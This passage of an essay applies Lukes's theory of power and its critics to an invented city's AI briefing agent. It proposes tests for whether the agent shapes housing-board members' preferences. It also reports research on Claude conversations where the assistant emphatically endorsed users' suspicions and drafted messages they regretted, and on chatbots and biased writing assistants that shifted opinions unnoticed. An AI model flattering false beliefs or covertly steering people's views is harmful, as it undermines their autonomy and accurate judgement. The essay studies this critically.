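If only four options were on both lists, the estimate would be 24 × 20 / 4 = 120, and the teams would have found 40 of them. Polsby would then look right, at least about these files. Each team would have drawn mostly different options from a very large supply, so the city couldn't fairly blame the agent for omitting the ones a particular team happened to like.

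The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same things. To check for this, the city could add a suitable vacant flat to the records of each of 20 closed files, without telling the teams or the agent, and count how many of the 20 each of them reports.

Agreement between the teams wouldn't show that the omissions mattered. The board would also have to choose some of the missing options when it saw them, and the city would then have to rerun those cases and find a change to the agent's data, instructions or model that made the options appear. If either step fails, Wolfinger's doubts remain reasonable. If both succeed and the teams agree, the objection has little force against this agent, though it would still apply to options that neither team could imagine and to things that tenants have learned not to want.

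## Whether shaped preferences can be told from free ones

Two opposed teams may agree on which options an AI agent left out, but neither can say what the members of a housing board would have wanted if nobody had shaped their wishes. The split-briefing test only compares the agent's influence with the housing officers'. To conclude that the agent has displaced the members' own preferences, somebody has to say what those preferences would have been, and Lukes's critics think the investigator always supplies that answer.

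### Who decides what people really want

Lukes tried to let the people concerned settle the question by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy. In 1981 Ted Benton replied that such conditions may never exist, so an outsider has to imagine what people would choose if they did. The outsider must also decide how much of A's power has to disappear before B's choice counts, and why this imagined situation should matter more than countless others. It is also hard to rule out the influence of third parties. If the invented city switches off its agent, newspapers and landlords may still shape what the board's members want.

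*A Critical Review on Power*, by a student reviewer, melonsea, quotes a political dilemma from Benton as an objection to Lukes. If outsiders respect what a subordinate group says it wants, they have no grounds for liberating it, but if they liberate it against its stated wishes, it hasn't liberated itself.

A mayor could easily run into this problem. Suppose the members say they want speed, but the mayor stops their AI briefings because he believes they really want tenants to have more choice. He has acted on a theory about their minds to interfere with the people who have the legal right to decide. If he then chooses the policy for them, their authority is as hollow as before, with the mayor in the agent's place.

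Lukes accepts much of this. He agrees that the third face requires a standpoint outside the beliefs and desires of the people under study, since the claim is that something has distorted them. But he denies that this is inherently condescending. He cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on a woman who has no property rights, no schooling and no right to divorce, and who will probably be beaten if she looks for work. If she says she endorses a tradition of purity and self-denial, it isn't clear that her endorsement should settle the matter. John Stuart Mill argued similarly about Victorian women, while noting that more and more of them understood their situation perfectly well.

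Lukes also no longer looks for one correct list of real interests. What counts as a real interest depends on what the investigator wants to explain and how, and the investigator has to justify both. A believer who refuses a life-saving operation for fear of damnation has an interest in staying alive and another in living by her faith. Lukes does not settle which of them is real.

This reply is candid, but it means that two investigators with different purposes could study the same board, reach opposite verdicts on whether the agent dominates it, and each be right by their own standard. The city can reduce this problem by choosing its standard before it sees any results. It might decide, for example, that a preference counts as distorted if members drop it after learning something the briefings left out. Benton could still ask why the city chose that standard, but nobody could pick one to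 suit the outcome. His paradox is also much weaker if the city changes only what the members know and then lets them decide.

People can also lose a desire without anyone causing it. The social theorist Jon Elster illustrates this with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He thought it implausible that rulers could deliberately produce this sort of resignation, because trying to produce it would prevent it. Lukes answers that Elster never establishes this, and that power can shape desires without anyone intending it to. Whoever is right, members of a housing board may stop caring about tenants' choice simply because the city has so few flats. Watching a single board over several years can't separate the effect of the shortage from that of the AI briefings, but comparing it with boards briefed by officers can, because they face the same shortage.

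### Whether a measure of power can be neutral

The political scientist Colin Hay objected to Lukes's picture of people who can't see their own interests and an academic who can. He also complained that Lukes's definition of power mixes the question of who has power with the question of whether its use is legitimate. Hay wanted people with different politics to be able to agree on who has power before they argue about legitimacy.

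Hay gets support from Dahl's argument that we lose nothing by defining power and interests separately. Lukes answered Dahl in 2015 that if we need the idea of interests to understand power, we may have to face the difficulties it brings. Baldwin isn't persuaded and cites the sociologist Marion Levy, who warned that the more we put into a definition, the more becomes true by definition. Under Lukes's 1974 definition, someone who calls an agent's influence "power" has already declared it harmful, perhaps without checking.

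Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, respond that supposedly neutral definitions carry political judgements too. Their example is Keith Dowding's distinction between power and luck. Luck here means getting what you want without trying. Dowding calls a group "systematically lucky" if the way society works regularly brings it such luck. He includes capitalists, because elected governments have their own reasons to look after business. Lukes and Haglund object that this makes inequality look inevitable. The Scandinavian countries distribute income differently from other capitalist countries, so the power of capitalists depends partly on political choices. If we attribute that power to luck, we are less likely to ask who made those choices.

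The distinction is still useful for AI. Suppose the contractor that supplies the invented agent earns a fee for every file the city closes. The briefings dwell on waiting times, the members come to want speed, and the contractor's income rises without the contractor asking for any of this. Dowding suggests a way to tell whether the contractor is merely lucky. An actor with luck but no power can't respond when others challenge its interests. The board could vote for more choice, which would reduce the fees. If the contractor then has the briefings rewritten and wins the members back to speed, it has power over them. This test doesn't require anyone to decide whether speed is good for tenants.

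Dahl and Hay seem to have the better case on definitions, but Lukes and Haglund are right about the earlier step of deciding what to ask. Somebody had to ask about speed and choice instead of, say, rents, and that decision can't be settled by a neutral definition.

### When people only pretend to agree

A survey of what members want is useful only if they answer honestly. James Scott, who studied peasant resistance in Malaysia, argued in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* that people under domination often hide what they think.

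Scott drew on studies of slavery, serfdom, untouchability and prison camps. He called what subordinates say in front of the powerful the "public transcript", and most surviving evidence belongs to it. The "hidden transcript" is what they say in slave quarters, taverns and secret religious meetings. A historian who reads only the public transcript will mistake a performance for consent. Scott therefore rejected the theory that subordinates come to believe in the values that justify their position. He also rejected the weaker theory that they merely come to think their position inevitable, because slaves and peasants rebelled fairly often. These rebellions almost always failed, so if the rebels misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful.

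Lukes points out that Scott's evidence comes from places where coercion was open and severe, so one would expect a good deal of pretending. Scott himself thought that coercion tends to protect people from sincerely believing what they are forced to say. His evidence is therefore less informative about places where the pressure is mild or hard to see. Lukes also objects to interpreting every sign of agreement as tactical, because that assumes what Scott needs to prove. A person may pretend to accept some things and sincerely accept others.

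A housing board member who thinks the agent's advice is poor, but approves it because the city investigates refusals, hasn't had her preferences shaped. An evaluator who counted her as a convert would recommend better briefings, when she needs protection from the investigations. The city could have outside interviewers ask half the members, chosen by lottery, for signed answers and the other half for anonymous ones. If 70 per cent of the signed answers put speed first but only 50 per cent of the anonymous ones did, pretence would probably account for much of the gap.

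Scott allowed a few exceptions. Subordinates may come to accept their position if they can hope to rise out of it, or if the authorities abolish every space in which they could talk freely, as in some thought-reform camps. An office where an AI system transcribes all the meetings is far less controlled than a camp, but its members would have fewer places to say what they think of the system, so an investigator would find it harder to learn their views.

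### A valley where few people protested

If people stay quiet because somebody has power over them, they should speak up when that power weakens. The political scientist John Gaventa looked for evidence of this in the Clear Fork Valley, in the Appalachian coalfields of Kentucky and Tennessee. His *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) builds on the ideas of Bachrach and Lukes. A British-owned company held most of the valley's land, and many residents were poor, but for decades few of them challenged the company. Gaventa argued that repeated defeats had taught them to expect failure, and that many eventually stopped seeing their situation as open to dispute.

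In the 1970s, residents who had formed community organisations began to press the company about its land and the taxes it paid. Their grievances appeared as soon as complaining became less hopeless, which suggests they had not been content all along. But there are at least three explanations for the change. The residents may have held the grievances for years and kept quiet, as Scott would expect. They may have come to want something new once they could imagine getting it, as Lukes would expect. Or the organisers may have persuaded them, in which case one influence replaced another, as Benton feared.

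Scott thought Gaventa's book supported both of the theories he rejected and lacked something that his own account supplied. Gaventa (2019), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, returned to the subject after commentators had explained rural support for Donald Trump with stereotypes about Appalachian culture. He emphasises the widespread resistance, past and present, that they had overlooked, so outsiders may underestimate resistance in valleys that seem quiet.

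Timing would help to separate the explanations, because people who have been pretending can say what they think within days of feeling safe, whereas changing one's mind usually takes longer. Gaventa couldn't choose when the company's hold would weaken or interview everybody the following week, but a city can choose when to weaken an AI agent's hold and can interview everybody a week later.

### Taking the agent away

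None of these writers proposed a withdrawal test for AI, but one follows from Lukes's advice to watch what people do when power relaxes. The city would stop the AI briefings for some boards, continue them for others, and track what the members of both groups want.

Studying an unplanned outage would take less effort, but the outage would hit every board at once and leave no unaffected board for comparison. Replacing the agent with another developer's model is also less informative. If both models favour speed, the members' views may not change even though AI briefings are sustaining them.

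In the invented example, 60 boards have used the agent for several years, and 70 per cent of their 300 members put speed first. A lottery divides the boards into three groups of 20. The first group keeps its AI briefings, the second gets the same facts in a plain table, and the third gets no briefings. Here are two possible results after six months.

| Briefings during the six months | If the agent's presentation sustained the preference | If its information sustained the preference |
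|---|---|---|
| AI briefings continue | 70% | 70% |
| Plain table of the same facts | 46% | 68% |
| No briefings | 45% | 45% |

In the right-hand column, the members mainly lose information when the agent is switched off. They no longer know how long families wait, but they still receive letters from tenants who want a choice, so they give more weight to choice. The bottom row is the same in both columns, so a city that only switched the agent off would see support for speed fall by 25 points in either case and might conclude that the members had recovered their freedom.

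Lost skill can produce a similar result. If the agent has calculated waiting times for years, the members may no longer be able to read the plain table, and support for speed would fall in that group too. The city should give each member a few practice files and ask how much longer a family would wait under each option. If support drops only among members who calculate the wait incorrectly, they need training, and the drop is poor evidence that the agent imposed anything on them.

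The members' earlier preference may also have been a habit. Before the agent arrived, they may have put choice first because the board always had, and they may go back to it now because they remember how those meetings went. We can't conclude that an old preference is free because it came before the AI, or that a new one is free because it survives, since either may be a habit.

For this reason, the withdrawal test, like the split-briefing trial, should end with members learning what the briefings left out and how they worked. The city should then ask members whether they still put speed first and whether they object to how they came to do so. A member could reasonably answer yes to both. Some might disown a good argument just because a machine wrote it, so the city could show the missing information first and identify the source only after members had answered the first question.

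### What people do in conversations with Claude

The largest study of how an AI assistant might distort its users' judgement comes from the assistant's developer, Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions don't match their values.

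They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could distort her view of reality by telling her the forest is scrubland. It could distort her value judgement by pressing her to put economic needs above nature when she otherwise wouldn't. Or it could distort her action by drafting a public comment that doesn't express her position but that she sends because she is short of time.

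One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". No researcher read the conversations. On a test set, over 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since two people choosing levels at random would meet it about 63 per cent of the time.

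The ratings measure the potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and knows far more than the patient. The potential for disempowerment exists whether or not the doctor abuses that power. They also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. The table combines the study's figures with the rounded rates from Anthropic's summary.

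| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Signs of distorted action could outnumber cases of severe potential because the researchers also looked for those signs in conversations with moderate potential. Mild potential was much more common, appearing in one in 50 to one in 70 conversations for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

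In the typical case of distorted belief, a user brought a suspicion or a grand idea and Claude agreed with it emphatically. Some users then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In the typical case of distorted action, Claude drafted a message to a partner or relative, which the user sent and regretted. One cluster of about 50 such conversations included remarks like "it wasn't me". Anthropic stresses that users asked for all this and that Claude complied rather than pushing them. A developer has an obvious interest in that reading, but the clusters support it, since users repeatedly asked what to do and seldom objected to the answer.

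### What the users thought of it

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average.

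This is roughly what Lukes would predict, because people who have come to believe something false have no reason to complain about it. But the ratings aren't a fair sample, because people tend to rate conversations they find very good or very bad. Each rating also applies to the whole conversation.

The potential for moderate or severe distortion rose in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or better models may have produced fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so that the remaining problems made up a larger share of the sample. Training directly on high ratings could make the problem worse. In a separate test with 360 artificial prompts, a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

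For the third face, the most important result in the main sample is that the researchers found no sign that anyone's value judgements had actually changed in an inauthentic way. Such changes may be rare, but the method detects them only when users recognise the problem and mention it in the same conversation, and someone whose values have shifted will usually feel that the new ones are her own. The study therefore can't show how often Claude changes what people want. Its definition of authenticity also raises Benton's question again, since a transcript seldom shows what a person's values were before the conversation. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they mostly measure potential.

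The study also had no comparison group. A user who regrets sending a message that Claude drafted might have sent a worse one without help. Testing this would require an experiment.

### Chatbots that argue and assistants that suggest

Experiments on political persuasion do have comparison groups. For a 2025 paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about a total of 707 political issues. The models changed people's opinions. Additional training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 per cent, and different instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Models persuaded mostly by supplying large amounts of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

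The researchers questioned some participants again a month after a single conversation and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained. If a board read a new briefing every month, each one might renew the effect before it wore off.

Participants in those experiments knew they were discussing politics with a chatbot. A writing assistant can influence people less openly. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some of them with an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and favoured one side. In a survey after the task, people who had used the assistant had shifted their views towards that side, and most of them hadn't noticed that the suggestions were biased. Showing people similar suggestions as ordinary text had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the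 shift. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the shift.

That last result is a problem for any test that relies on reflection. If the housing board's members learn how the briefings worked and still want speed, they may have considered the matter and approved, or the explanation may have left the influence intact, as the warnings did. If they change their minds, that is fairly good evidence that they reject the influence, as long as the city has checked that they aren't simply reacting against the machine. Rejection is therefore stronger evidence than approval. A survey taken straight after writing also can't show whether an effect would last a month, let alone a board's term of office.

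### Influence, regret and rule

The persuasion and writing experiments are good evidence of influence, because the researchers randomly assigned people to AI systems. They don't show whether people would reject that influence. Someone who changes her mind after hearing twenty facts may be glad if the facts are true but feel cheated if a quarter are false. To find out, the researchers would have had to correct the errors and ask her again.

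The messages that Claude's users regretted come closest to influence that people reject on reflection. The users judged these messages themselves, so the investigator doesn't need a theory of their real interests. But such cases make up only about one conversation in 5,600, and users who regret a message that went badly don't always regret that someone else wrote it. Users who adopted false beliefs mostly didn't reject the influence, so the investigator has to rely on an outside judgement to call them misled. Lukes seems right that this can be reasonable, since an investigator can doubt that a man's colleagues work for an intelligence service without having a complete theory of human interests.

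None of this evidence shows AI systems ruling anyone. In the experiments, researchers chose which way the chatbots argued and the assistants leaned. In the Claude conversations, the assistant mostly strengthened whatever each user brought to it, which would push a million users in many different directions. An AI system would rule a group of decision-makers if it determined what they wanted, in a consistent direction over many decisions, and they couldn't easily free themselves from it. To find evidence of that, researchers would have to follow people who hold an office, such as members of a real housing board, long enough to see whether their decisions change along with their opinions.
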